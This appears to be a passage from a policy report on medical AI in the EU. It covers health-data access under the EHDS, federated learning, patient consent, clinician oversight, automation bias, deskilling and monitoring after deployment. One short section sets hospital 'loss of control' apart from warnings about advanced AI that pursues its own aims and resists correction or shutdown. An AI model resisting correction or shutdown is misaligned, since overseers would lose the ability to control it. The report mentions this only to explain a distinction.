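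The two laws take effect in an awkward order for developers. From 2 August 2028, makers of high-risk medical AI must examine their data for gaps and biases. But McCann FitzGerald's *EHDS Regulation* confirms that most of the secondary-use rules apply only from March 2029, and a company that applied for data on the first day might not receive any until November 2029. Until then, it has to rely on agreements with individual hospitals or on projects such as EUCAIM.

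Osborne Clarke's *European Health Data Space Regulation and TEHDAS2 lay down a new roadmap* (2026) describes TEHDAS2, a joint European project to turn the legal framework into a working system. SHAIPED, a €4 million EU project with partners in 11 member states, helps access bodies set up procedures for developers of AI medical devices. It runs until 2028, so it should finish before access bodies receive their first applications under the new rules.

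### Shared formats and shared meaning

Even researchers with a permit can't do much with records they misread. Suppose a patient has her blood sugar tested at two hospitals. One records "glucose 126", in milligrams per decilitre, and notes that she had fasted overnight. The other records "glucose 7.0", in millimoles per litre, and doesn't note whether she had fasted.

If the hospitals used the same file format, either computer could open the other's record and put the number in the right field. But a program set up for milligrams per decilitre would treat 7.0 as a life-threatening emergency, so the hospitals also have to agree on what the entry means, starting with the unit. The two figures are the same concentration, because one millimole of glucose per litre is about 18 milligrams per decilitre.

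The records still mean different things. After a night without food, this glucose result is on the threshold for diagnosing diabetes, but an hour after lunch it is normal. Software can convert the units years later, but it can't determine when the patient last ate if nobody recorded it.

Hospitals and research centres hold clinical data in different formats and with different characteristics, according to Pastor, who leads UNICA's work at a research institute in Valencia. The project addresses this with conceptual modelling, in which specialists write down exactly what each item in a record means and how it relates to the others. The aim is for institutions to share an interpretation of the data as well as a format.

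### How far common standards should go

In the working group's argument over common data standards and national autonomy, Martí-Bonmatí didn't tell Europa Press which members took which side.

One argument for common standards is that they reduce the number of translations needed between countries' health records. By one count, there are 29 national health systems, which form 406 pairs. If each country kept its own way of recording care, engineers might have to reconcile the records of every pair. With a common standard, they would need only 29 translations, one for each country. AI developers would also have to prepare their software for only one kind of record instead of 29.

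However, EU law leaves the organisation of healthcare to the member states, and a new standard costs the most for countries with old computer systems or many small hospitals. Doctors and nurses may also have to fill in more fields for the benefit of researchers.

As a compromise, the EHDS regulation lets hospitals organise their own databases as they like but requires their record systems to be able to exchange certain types of data in a European format. According to the NHRPH, providers must use this format for records and prescriptions from 2029, and all record systems that the regulation covers need certification by 2031.

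This works well for a list of a patient's medicines but less well for AI because, as the glucose example shows, a common export format can't supply details that staff never recorded. Standards good enough for training models would have to influence how hospitals document everyday care, and governments are likely to resist that most. The academies may have chosen the word "incentivise" in Recommendation 6 for this reason, since a government could pay hospitals to record more detail without forcing them to.

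### Sending the model to the data

Hospitals can also use federated learning to train a model together without handing over their records. A coordinator sends the same model to every hospital. Each hospital trains it on its own patients' records and sends back the changed model settings. The coordinator averages these settings, sends out the new version and repeats the process until the model stops improving. In ordinary pooling, hospitals instead send copies of their records to a central database, where developers train a model on all of them.

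The average usually gives more weight to hospitals with more patients. If a hospital with 900 patients ends a round with a setting of 0.50 and one with 100 patients ends it with 0.80, the new value is 0.9 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.53. The small hospital therefore has little influence, and the shared model may work poorly for its patients if they differ from those at other hospitals.

Several European projects use this method. UNICA plans to build on EUCAIM with a federated network for cancer data. According to ICT&health's *European hospitals test federated cardiology data platform*, seven hospitals are testing DataTools4Heart, a heart disease platform, on real clinical data. CVDLINK, another heart project, keeps raw patient data on the hospitals' own servers. CVDLINK's *Building trustworthy AI for cardiovascular health* (2026) presents this as a way to protect privacy, limit data breaches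 and leave hospitals in control.

A thief who broke into the coordinator's computer wouldn't find a database of patients. But the settings that hospitals send back can reveal information about the records used to produce them, so the coordinator may have to add random noise or encryption, and too much noise makes the model less accurate. The GDPR still applies, because each hospital is processing its patients' data for a new purpose. CVDLINK's partners signed a joint agreement on which data they may use, how to protect them and what to do if something goes wrong.

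Federated learning also makes interoperability more important. A researcher with a pooled database could plot the glucose results, see one cluster around 126 and another around 7, and realise that the hospitals use different units. In a federated project nobody sees all the values together, so the mismatch could go into the model unnoticed. Hospitals have to agree beforehand on what their data mean, and each one needs the computers and staff to do its share of the training.

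Pooling data is often easier when records are messy or each hospital has only a few relevant patients. Federated learning makes more sense for well-standardised data that hospitals can't or won't copy.

### When a smaller dataset is enough

The academies want research on smaller, carefully selected datasets, which could reduce the need to share data. Fewer patients would have their records exposed, and small companies would find it easier to compete with those that can afford huge datasets.

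A smaller, carefully selected dataset can be as useful as a larger one because errors increase the amount of data a developer needs. Suppose half the scans in a collection show cancer, and 20% of the labels are wrong at random. The measured difference between "cancer" and "healthy" scans shrinks to 60% of its true size, and a developer needs almost three times as many scans to detect it equally well. On this simple model, 3,600 scans with correct labels are as useful as 10,000 with the faulty ones. It could be cheaper to pay specialists to check 3,600 scans than to negotiate access to another 6,400.

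A small dataset is most likely to be enough when the task is narrow, the equipment is consistent and the developer starts from a model that has already learned general image features from a larger collection. It is also often enough for simple risk formulas that use only a few facts about each patient. It is much less likely to be enough when a disease takes many forms or when the model has to work for groups that each make up a small share of patients. If a dataset contains scans from 1,000 patients and 2% of them belong to a minority group, it includes only 20 patients from that group, however carefully a specialist has labelled the scans.

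A model may also fail in an ordinary clinic if researchers leave blurred scans and patients with several illnesses out of its training data, because the remaining examples are unusually clean.

Testing the software requires many cases even when training it doesn't. In the sandbox example, finding 90 of 100 cancers left the software's true sensitivity uncertain by about 11 percentage points. Finding 450 of 500 would narrow the range to between 87% and 92%. Better training methods can't remove this uncertainty, so hospitals would still have to share data, or at least results, to test the finished software.

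### The objection about consent

The NHRPH has a more basic objection to the EHDS. It argues that the regulation presumes patients agree to share their data unless they object, and leaves them to find out how to object. A patient's rights then depend on whether she knows about the scheme, can work out the procedure and has the time to follow it. The council wants explicit, informed consent instead.

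The report's strongest evidence is about what people understand. It cites the King Baudouin Foundation, a Belgian charity, which reports that 80% of patients in Belgium don't know what "health data" are and a third of the population has low health literacy. People can hardly make an informed choice about sharing health data if they don't know what they are.

The council has allies in Belgium, where in February 2025 patients, psychologists' associations and the League for Human Rights challenged decrees related to the EHDS before the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court. They argued that the decrees breached medical confidentiality and the right to free and informed consent.

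Other parts of the NHRPH's criticism go too far. Researchers need a permit, must work in the secure environment and may not try to identify anyone, yet the council describes the sharing as unlimited and says that those who gain access have no obligations in return. Fines for the most serious violations, such as extracting personal data, can reach €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The council also fears that insurers and banks might one day ask for access. The regulation forbids them to use the data against individuals, but the council argues that protection depends on the leaders of the day, and a future parliament could change the rule.

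Financial incentives are another concern. The NHRPH describes deals in which a drug company pays for a hospital's AI tool, collects patient data through it and stops paying once it has enough. The hospital must then pay for the tool or withdraw it. The council expects that large-scale data sales could become very attractive to hospitals short of funds. Recommendation 6 could strengthen or weaken this incentive, depending on what governments reward. Paying hospitals to prepare data carries less risk than letting them profit from each sale.

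Explicit consent can seriously underrepresent patients with low health literacy. Suppose 60% of patients with good health literacy sign a consent form, but only 30% of those with low literacy do. If the second group makes up a third of all patients, it will make up only a fifth of the data. Models trained on those data might then work worse for the people the council wants to protect. An opt-out system avoids most of this bias, but partly by including people who don't know they can opt out.

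Ethical review is one way to protect people who never make that choice. Under the regulation, whether an ethics committee must examine a request depends largely on national law. France already has a system of ethical review. *Évaluation éthique et scientifique du partage des données de santé* (2026), by the patients' federation France Assos Santé, calls on the government to keep both ethical and scientific review when it adapts French law, and to listen to patients. A committee can reject a project that is legal but pointless, which individual patients can rarely judge for themselves.

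The NHRPH also proposes letting people trace in real time which of their data someone is using and why. This goes further than the regulation, under which access bodies publish the permits they issue. A patient can see from a public list that someone is studying Finnish lung scans, but not whether hers are among them. Governments could add such tracing, next to an opt-out button, to the websites where patients already read their records, and write to everyone before March 2029 to explain how to use it.

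## Human oversight and staff training

Better data can reduce a medical AI system's errors but can't eliminate them, so the academies want clinicians to catch the rest. They want humans to strictly supervise high-risk systems, and they want AI to empower clinicians but never replace them.

Supervision could mean anything from checking every result to reviewing a sample once a month, and "replace" is just as vague. In the MASAI trial, a radiologist read every mammogram, but software replaced the second radiologist for most of them. The academies presumably object to replacing doctors but not to handing over some of their tasks, since objecting to that too would rule out some of the best-tested medical AI.

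### Four ways to divide the work

Hospitals can combine clinicians and software in several ways, and each leaves a different opening for mistakes.

| Arrangement | What the clinician does | How a disease could go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| AI as second reader | Reads every case; a colleague settles disagreements | Clinician and program both miss it, or the colleague sides with the wrong one |
| AI sorts cases by urgency | Reads every case, in the order the program suggests | The program ranks the patient too low and she waits too long |
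| Clinician approves each output | Checks a finished result before anyone acts on it | The clinician signs without looking closely |
| AI handles low-risk cases alone | Sees only the cases the program refers | The program misses it and nobody else looks |

When the program is used as a second reader, it can't influence the radiologist's opinion if she records it before she sees the program's. A doctor who watches the program's marks appear on a live image doesn't have that protection.

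Sorting cases by urgency can save time in emergencies. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, describes a trial at four stroke centres. Software checked CT scans for blocked brain arteries and alerted the team, and procedures to remove the clot began about 11 minutes sooner. The trial was too small to show whether patients recovered better.

However, sorting scans doesn't add any radiologists, so each scan that moves up the list pushes others back. Suppose a radiologist has 20 scans waiting and each takes ten minutes to read. She would finish the fifth scan after 50 minutes, but after 200 if the program wrongly moved it to the end. A limit on how long any scan can wait would be a simple safeguard.

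Many doctors' organisations prefer that a doctor approve each output. The World Medical Association's *WMA Statement on Artificial and Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care* (2025) calls this "physician-in-the-loop", meaning that a licensed physician must review all AI outputs, and have the final say on them, before they affect care. This is the strictest arrangement on paper, but in practice its strictness depends on the time available, since a doctor who has to approve 60 results an hour has an average of one minute for each.

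Some evidence already supports autonomous use. Sánchez cites a trial in which a program checked 900 people with diabetes for eye damage, without a specialist reviewing its results. Its sensitivity was 87.2%, meaning it missed about one in eight people with the condition, and its specificity was 90.7%. That may still be better than no eye examination, which is the alternative in some places. The World Medical Association accepts that AI may act independently in specific, well-defined tasks if people remain accountable. This is hard to reconcile with its rule that a physician must review every output.

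### What Article 14 requires

Human oversight is one of the AI Act's postponed high-risk duties. Article 14 places most of the work on providers, who must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, its setting and how independently it acts. The provider can build these measures into the software or specify steps for the hospital to carry out.

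The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, notice when it malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse a result and stop the system. Article 14 also requires the provider to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, their tendency to rely too much on the output.

A separate article on deployers requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. A junior radiographer who notices an error can't do much about it without the authority to overrule the program. Support presumably includes enough time, though the Act doesn't set a minimum.

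Article 14 doesn't require a clinician to approve every result. It requires two people to confirm a result only for certain biometric systems that identify people at a distance, such as face recognition. All four arrangements could therefore be legal for a medical product. A company that wanted its program to handle low-risk patients on its own would still have to explain how anyone could oversee it effectively.

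### How well clinicians catch AI's mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation. A 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez summarises, clearly demonstrated it in medicine. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the share fell from 82% to 46%.

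These figures exaggerate the danger in everyday screening. The researchers made the suggestions wrong in 12 of 40 cases, a far higher error rate than a product in clinical use would have, and the radiologists knew that no patient depended on their answers. The experiment still shows that long experience only partly protects radiologists against wrong suggestions.

A newer trial tested whether training helps. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course worked through six fictitious cases and could consult GPT-4o. For one group, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the model's suggestions (in three of the six cases, according to Sánchez). About 70% of the physicians consulted the model, and the group with the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

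Every participant had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse. But it weakens the idea that making doctors aware of automation bias, as Article 14 envisages, is enough to prevent it.

Clinicians can also make mistakes when the software fails to flag a problem. In a 2026 study that Sánchez describes, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it. They seem to have taken the absence of a mark as a sign that the image was normal.

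This needn't make AI harmful overall. Suppose a program marks 90 of 100 cancers. Of the ten it misses, a reader working alone would find about seven, and a reader relying on the program about four. Patients as a group are still better off if the program's marks help the reader find more than three extra cancers among the other 90, which may be how AI-supported screening found more cancers in MASAI. But the three patients whose cancers the reader would have found without the program are worse off.

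Wrong advice from people can also mislead doctors. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from AI or from a human expert.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

Unlike automation bias, which affects decisions made with the software, deskilling is a decline in what clinicians can do without it, because they have stopped practising or paying the same attention. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. The doctor removes any adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites an analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found at least one adenoma in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without it.

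In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. The centres used it on some days and not on others, so the researchers could compare the doctors' unaided work before and after its introduction. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years of experience.

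| | Examinations | At least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Three months before AI, unaided | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after, unaided | 648 | 22.4% |
| Three months after, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by six percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who are used to AI become less motivated and focused without it. They also suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated AI's benefits if the doctors in them had already become worse at working unaided. Zhou considers this second claim hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each trial had used AI before.

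The study was observational, and other things also changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They carried out 1,382 examinations in the second period, up from 795 in the first. The later patients in the unaided group were slightly younger, and the analysis adjusted for age only by grouping patients as under 60 or 60 and over. The researchers also had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, and busy doctors may have hurried.

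The last row of the table is another reason for caution. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas less often than they had without it a few months earlier. Either their own detection had fallen so far that the software couldn't make up for it, or something else, such as the workload or the mix of patients, reduced detection both with and without AI. The data can't show which explanation is right. Three months seems a short time for such experienced doctors to lose a skill, so reduced attention is more plausible than lost ability.

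A Norwegian trial found no such decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. (Yuichi Mori worked on both studies.) The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% before to 39.5% during, then fell to 36.3% after. This final rate was no different from the first after adjustment for the patients' characteristics.

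The two results are compatible because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may therefore be temporary. However, their trial could have missed a modest effect, particularly among the seven less experienced doctors. Three of them performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and they had gained up to two years of practice in the meantime, which could have hidden a loss.

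van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter about the Polish study, prefer to call the change "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably does part of a job, clinicians practise that part less and can give more attention to the rest. They compare this to calculators and autopilot, and consider it dangerous only if hospitals don't preserve the skills staff need when the tool fails. They propose regular periods with the AI switched off and separate checks of performance with and without it. In their reply, the Polish researchers called their own work hypothesis-generating and asked for better trials.

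For such a check to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, a hospital would need about 820 unaided examinations in each period. The Polish doctors averaged 76 each across both periods combined. A hospital could therefore monitor a large department this way, but it would detect only a very large decline in an individual doctor's performance.

### Can a clinician make an accurate system worse?

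The strongest argument against compulsory human approval is that the clinician may be less accurate than the AI. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which 50 physicians worked through complex written cases. According to Sánchez, their median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%, so physicians who could use the model gained little of its advantage.

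Simple arithmetic shows how this can happen. Suppose a program is right in 92 of 100 cases. A doctor reviews every result, corrects half of the eight errors and wrongly overrules 5% of the correct answers. She gains four correct answers and loses 4.6, so accuracy falls to 91.4%. If the program were right in only 70 cases, the same doctor would gain 15 and lose 3.5, raising accuracy to 81.5%. In general, if a is the program's accuracy, review helps only when

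share of errors corrected ÷ share of correct answers overruled > a/(1 − a)

As programs improve, human review becomes harder to justify on accuracy alone. When a program is 92% accurate, review by a doctor improves accuracy only if the doctor is more than 11.5 times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one. At 99% accuracy, the doctor must be more than 99 times as likely.

Evidence from 2026 supports parts of this argument. In the Kenyan trial by Agweyu and colleagues, clinicians did not use much of the software's sound advice. Sánchez concludes that AI has improved doctors' performance in narrow detection tasks but not in open-ended diagnosis, though the conclusion about diagnosis is based only on the trial by Goh and colleagues.

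One reply is that written cases overstate the model's ability, because someone has already questioned the patient, examined her and decided which facts to include. Bean and colleagues found that models lost most of their advantage when members of the public had to supply the facts themselves. Therefore, a model's score on a prepared case can't show how well it would do alone in a clinic. This reply is weaker for mammograms, where the program and the radiologist see the same image.

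Supporters of oversight also point out that a program can be accurate on average and fail badly in a particular hospital. Sánchez describes a commercial model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hundreds of American hospitals used before anyone had tested it independently. It missed two-thirds of cases, and 88% of its alerts were false. The clinicians who received those alerts hadn't recognised how poorly it performed overall, because they saw one patient at a time. The example therefore supports independent testing more strongly than it supports having a clinician sign off each result.

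The formula also gives all mistakes equal weight. A doctor who wrongly overrules the program on minor matters but catches an error that would have killed a patient may be worth keeping even if total accuracy falls.

Review is most useful when the clinician has information the program lacks, or can check its result quickly. Sánchez suggests this may explain the difference between tasks. A radiologist can inspect a marked spot in seconds, but checking a proposed diagnosis can take as much thought as reaching one. If so, the EU would do better to require evidence on how clinicians and software perform together than to require approval of every output. Trials could also include a group in which the software works alone, at least on stored cases, so that regulators can see whether the clinician improves the results.

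### Two meanings of "loss of control"

In its launch announcement, EASAC mentions AI researchers' warnings about losing control of the technology. It separately lists "a loss of human control" among the dangers in healthcare, along with data breaches and bias. Europa Press describes the loss of human control in healthcare as losing control over certain decisions.

A hospital can lose control of its AI software when doctors stop questioning it or staff forget how to work without it. Researchers' warnings about loss of control usually concern advanced AI systems that pursue their own aims and that people can no longer correct or shut down. The hospital's software doesn't resist being switched off, but patients may suffer if staff can no longer manage without it.

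In both problems, formal authority over a system is of little use to people who can't tell when it is wrong. The studies of automation bias support that point, but they provide no evidence on whether advanced AI will escape human control, because a program that marks polyps doesn't make plans that it could hide. The warnings about advanced AI don't show that a mammography program is any more dangerous, so they would be a poor reason to reject one that has done well in a trial.

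The distinction may become less clear as hospitals adopt AI agents, which carry out a series of steps by themselves, such as searching records, ordering a test and booking a follow-up. Sánchez expects agents' errors to build up from step to step and be harder to trace. A hospital could limit the risk by deciding which steps an agent may take without permission.

### Training staff

In their seventh recommendation, the academies ask policymakers to fund training across disciplines and continuing professional development for clinicians, developers and decision-makers. Including developers and decision-makers is sensible. A hospital manager who doesn't understand positive predictive value can buy a program that overwhelms the wards with false alarms, and training nurses won't fix that.

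The experiment with the 20-hour course suggests that general lessons about AI aren't enough for clinicians. Sánchez recommends habits such as settling on possible diagnoses before consulting the software, checking any disagreement explicitly and practising regularly without its help. Nobody has yet shown that these habits improve diagnosis, but the first at least ensures that doctors have their own conclusions to compare with the software's output.

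Some specialties have begun to turn such advice into courses. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy's *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy* covers preparation before a hospital adopts AI, core training and how doctors should maintain their competence. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), second-year medical students heard a lecture on AI's limitations and then worked with a chatbot in a custom web application.

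Trainees are the hardest group to plan for because they have not yet acquired the skills that experienced staff could lose. The early evidence is mildly encouraging. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who learned colonoscopy with AI later did better on quality measures than those trained conventionally, but the study covered only six doctors. Until larger studies appear, it seems prudent to have trainees do some of their work without AI. The World Medical Association also wants hospitals to have documented procedures for when AI fails, which all staff would need to rehearse.

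### Fitting AI into the working day

The fourth recommendation is to pay attention to usability and patient safety when hospitals fit AI into everyday work. Some of the Norwegian doctors found the software's sound signal disturbing but didn't mind the box it drew on the screen. Inspections also took longer with the software on. With the American sepsis model, staff had to respond to about seven false alerts for each correct one. People who learn that most alerts are false may reasonably start ignoring even the correct ones.

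Healthcare in Europe's *Clinician of the Future 2026* (2026) reports on an Elsevier survey of 2,757 clinicians in 118 countries, 49% of whom said they used AI at work. Asked what would increase their confidence in it, they mentioned easy integration into their existing work, strong evidence and clear oversight. And 39% said that tiredness had impaired their ability to treat patients effectively, which is a problem for any plan that relies on clinicians to stay alert for rare errors.

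Among those who used AI, 56% often or always used general tools. These mostly fall outside the AI Act's high-risk rules, so their makers don't have to design them for medical oversight. Frequent use of specialised clinical tools rose from 22% in 2025 to 34% in 2026. Elsevier's report favours specialised tools based on trusted clinical content, and Elsevier sells such tools.

Philips, which supplies AI to hospitals, reported that AI saves health professionals weeks of working time each year while health systems struggle to keep up, according to Euronews' *Clinicians are embracing AI faster than hospitals can handle, report finds* (2026). If hospitals use all of that time to see more patients, staff will have none of it left to check the software's results.

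Hospitals could start by recording how often staff overrule the software to see whether they are checking its output. Sánchez warns that this rate is hard to interpret, since a rate near zero could mean that the software is excellent or that nobody is checking. Hospitals could find out which by occasionally adding stored cases with a known error to those staff review, much as airports project images of fake weapons onto luggage scans to test their screeners.

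## Monitoring and updating AI systems after deployment

Planting known errors tests whether staff are paying attention, but a hospital also has to check that the software is still as accurate as when it arrived. The academies address this in their tenth recommendation, on independent monitoring and audits, and their fifth, on a learning health system that uses feedback from everyday care. In practice, both involve the same cycle of work.

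Suppose a hospital uses a program that flags possible lung cancer on chest X-rays. The hospital logs each result, the program's version and the radiologist's decision. Months later, it links these results to confirmed diagnoses and tests whether the program still finds as many cancers as before. If it doesn't, someone investigates, and the supplier corrects the program or the hospital withdraws it. The hospital tests any corrected version on its own patients before relying on it, then continues monitoring.

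*Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes software that supports much of this cycle. Radiologists can record whether they agree with a result, enter the right answer or report a poor image, and new models run silently before anyone sees their output. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework from Stanford that ties monitoring to specific actions when a system fails. This matters because a hospital that hasn't agreed beforehand when to switch a program off may spend months debating how to respond to worrying results.

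### Why accuracy changes

Performance can drift even if nobody changes the model. A new scanner may produce sharper images than those used to train the model, or a hospital may start treating older patients. Suppliers also update programs and scanner software, sometimes without doctors noticing.

When Google's mammography program was tested in London in late 2023, it recalled too many women. Kelly and colleagues attribute this to several changes since 2016, when the images used to set the program's threshold were taken, including newer scanners and human readers who had become more selective about whom they recalled. The program still ranked images as well as before, with an AUROC of 0.98 in both periods, so changing the threshold was a reasonable remedy. The researchers wanted the program to recall at most two percentage points more women than the first reader. After the change, it just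 met that target at one screening service, but at the other it still recalled 5.3 points more than the first reader.

Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems at a large Russian healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed the models or their thresholds. All four got worse:

| System | AUROC before use, in the first six months, and later | Calibration slope at the same times |
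|---|---|---|
| Deterioration in hospital | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| Diagnosis in specialist clinics | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| Outcome risk from scans | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

A calibration slope of 1 is ideal. When the slope is below 1, the model's high risk estimates tend to be too high and its low ones too low. Kopanitsa concludes that calibration fails before the ability to rank patients does. The first two systems clearly fit that pattern, but the scan-based system lost ranking ability within six months, while its calibration slope was still compatible with 1.

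The decline was more closely associated with missing and late data than with changes in the patients. For example, recent vital signs or laboratory results were more often unavailable when the first two systems made their predictions. This suggests that a hospital could harm a model's performance just by changing when nurses enter observations, although an association in one organisation doesn't prove that missing data caused the decline.

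### Late and missing diagnoses

A hospital can count an AI system's alarms the same day, but it has to wait to learn which were right. In Kopanitsa's study, it took up to three days to know whether a patient had deteriorated in hospital, and confirming a specialist diagnosis could take eight weeks. Interval breast cancers can take two years to appear after screening.

Some missed cancers never reach the hospital's records. Suppose 100 patients have lung cancer and the program's sensitivity has fallen from 90% to 80%. Of the 20 cancers it misses, radiologists find ten, and the other ten patients go home undiagnosed. The hospital knows of only 90 cancers, 80 of which the program flagged, so it calculates a sensitivity of 89% and the decline is almost invisible.

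Hospitals could ask radiologists to confirm every result, but radiologists often resist this and do it inconsistently, according to *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (2025). The paper proposes using language models to extract findings from the final radiology reports and compare them with the program's results. This is much cheaper, but a report isn't an independent check if the radiologist saw the program's marks before writing it. If both missed a tumour, the comparison would count the result as correct.

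### How many cases it takes to detect a decline

Even with perfect records, a small hospital would notice a fall in sensitivity very slowly. Suppose it accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 80%. The usual approximation for the number of confirmed cancers is:

n = [(1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.84 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) / (0.9 − 0.8)]² ≈ 69

The figures 1.645 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the 5% and the 80%. The hospital would investigate if the program had missed about 12 of the 69 cancers instead of the expected seven. At 20 cases a year, collecting 69 would take about three and a half years, during which the decline would have caused about seven additional misses.

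| Fall in sensitivity | Confirmed cases needed | One hospital with 20 cases a year | Ten such hospitals together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% to 70% | 20 | 1 year | 5 weeks |
| 90% to 80% | 69 | 3.5 years | 4 months |
| 90% to 85% | 252 | 12.6 years | 15 months |

This is a strong argument for pooled monitoring, but pooling works best when the same problem affects every hospital, as a faulty update would. If only one of the ten hospitals bought a new scanner and the AI system's sensitivity there fell by ten points, the average would fall by only one point. The pooled data must therefore include each site's equipment and software version, so that analysts can compare sites with similar setups.

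Checking for bias takes longer still. Kelly and colleagues estimate that a fairness test needs 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers in each group of patients. Their two London services found 73 in about two months. At that rate, it would take more than six years to reach 150 in a group that made up 5% of cases.

The hospital also needs its own baseline measurement, because its results may have differed from the manufacturer's from the first day. *Multi-Site Real-World Performance of Commercial AI for Pulmonary and Incidental Pulmonary Embolism* (2026) cites an analysis of programs that look for blood clots in the lungs. Average specificity was 94% in internal tests and 88% in external ones, so false alarms among patients without clots were twice as common in the external tests.

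### Earlier warning signs

Hospitals can track how many scans the program processes, how often it raises an alarm and whether the incoming data look different. This lets them notice that something has changed without waiting for diagnoses.

The Mayo Clinic in the United States monitors 17 imaging algorithms that it developed itself, which together run more than 10,000 times a week. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes the clinic's daily automatic alerts, weekly charts and yearly review of each algorithm. Before the clinic expanded its monitoring in 2024, the team often learned of a problem only when a radiologist complained that results were missing.

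In two cases, an algorithm's weekly number of runs fell to zero. Someone had changed the label on a type of brain scan, so the system no longer sent those scans to the first algorithm. Changes to the clinic's computer systems had cut off the second, which outlined the prostate for radiotherapy. The clinic retired the second algorithm because it already had an alternative.

A third problem was harder to spot because each failure looked like a separate fault. The yearly review showed that an algorithm for outlining arteries in the head and neck often crashed on large, thin-slice images from new CT scanners. Specialists needed a median of 44 minutes per case when starting from scratch, compared with 19 when the algorithm worked. The clinic stopped sending it such images while developers built a new model.

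These were mostly technical failures that produced no result, which are easier to detect than plausible but wrong results. Mayo's experience is therefore better evidence that simple checks work than that monitoring can catch a gradual loss of accuracy. The clinic also saves specialists' corrections to the outlines produced by three algorithms to use in developing later models, which is a small example of a learning health system.

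A warning sign doesn't always mean that patients are at risk. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) reports that Clalit, an Israeli health service, noticed in mid-2023 that the values of one blood test had shifted. The test was one of 48 inputs to Clalit's model for predicting hospital admissions. It had too little influence on the predictions for the shift to matter much, but a similar change in a more important input could have distorted them.

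Some dangerous changes produce no warning. If the hospital in the lung cancer example takes 2,000 X-rays a year and the program's specificity is 90%, the program will raise about 216 alarms. If its sensitivity fell from 90% to 80%, it would raise 214, and nobody would notice the difference.

Frequent checks also produce false warnings. If a hospital checks three measures for each of ten programs every week, and each check has a 5% false-alarm rate, it would get about 78 false warnings a year. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues for formal statistical tests that need few confirmed diagnoses, with separate tests for changes in the data and for loss of accuracy. Hospitals could then choose how many false warnings they are willing to investigate.

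### Legal duties after a product goes on sale

EU device law already requires manufacturers to monitor their products for as long as they are in use. Manufacturers must collect feedback from users under a written plan and act on what they learn. Makers of class IIa software must update a safety report at least every two years, and makers of class IIb, III and IVDR class C products must do so every year. The notified body audits the company at least once a year, but it mainly examines procedures and files and doesn't measure the program's accuracy in each hospital.

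A manufacturer must report a serious incident to the national authority within 15 days of learning about it, or within 10 days if a patient died or had an unexpected serious deterioration in health. The limit is two days for a serious threat to public health. EU device law requires governments only to encourage hospitals and patients to report, though some countries, including Germany and France, make reporting mandatory for health professionals.

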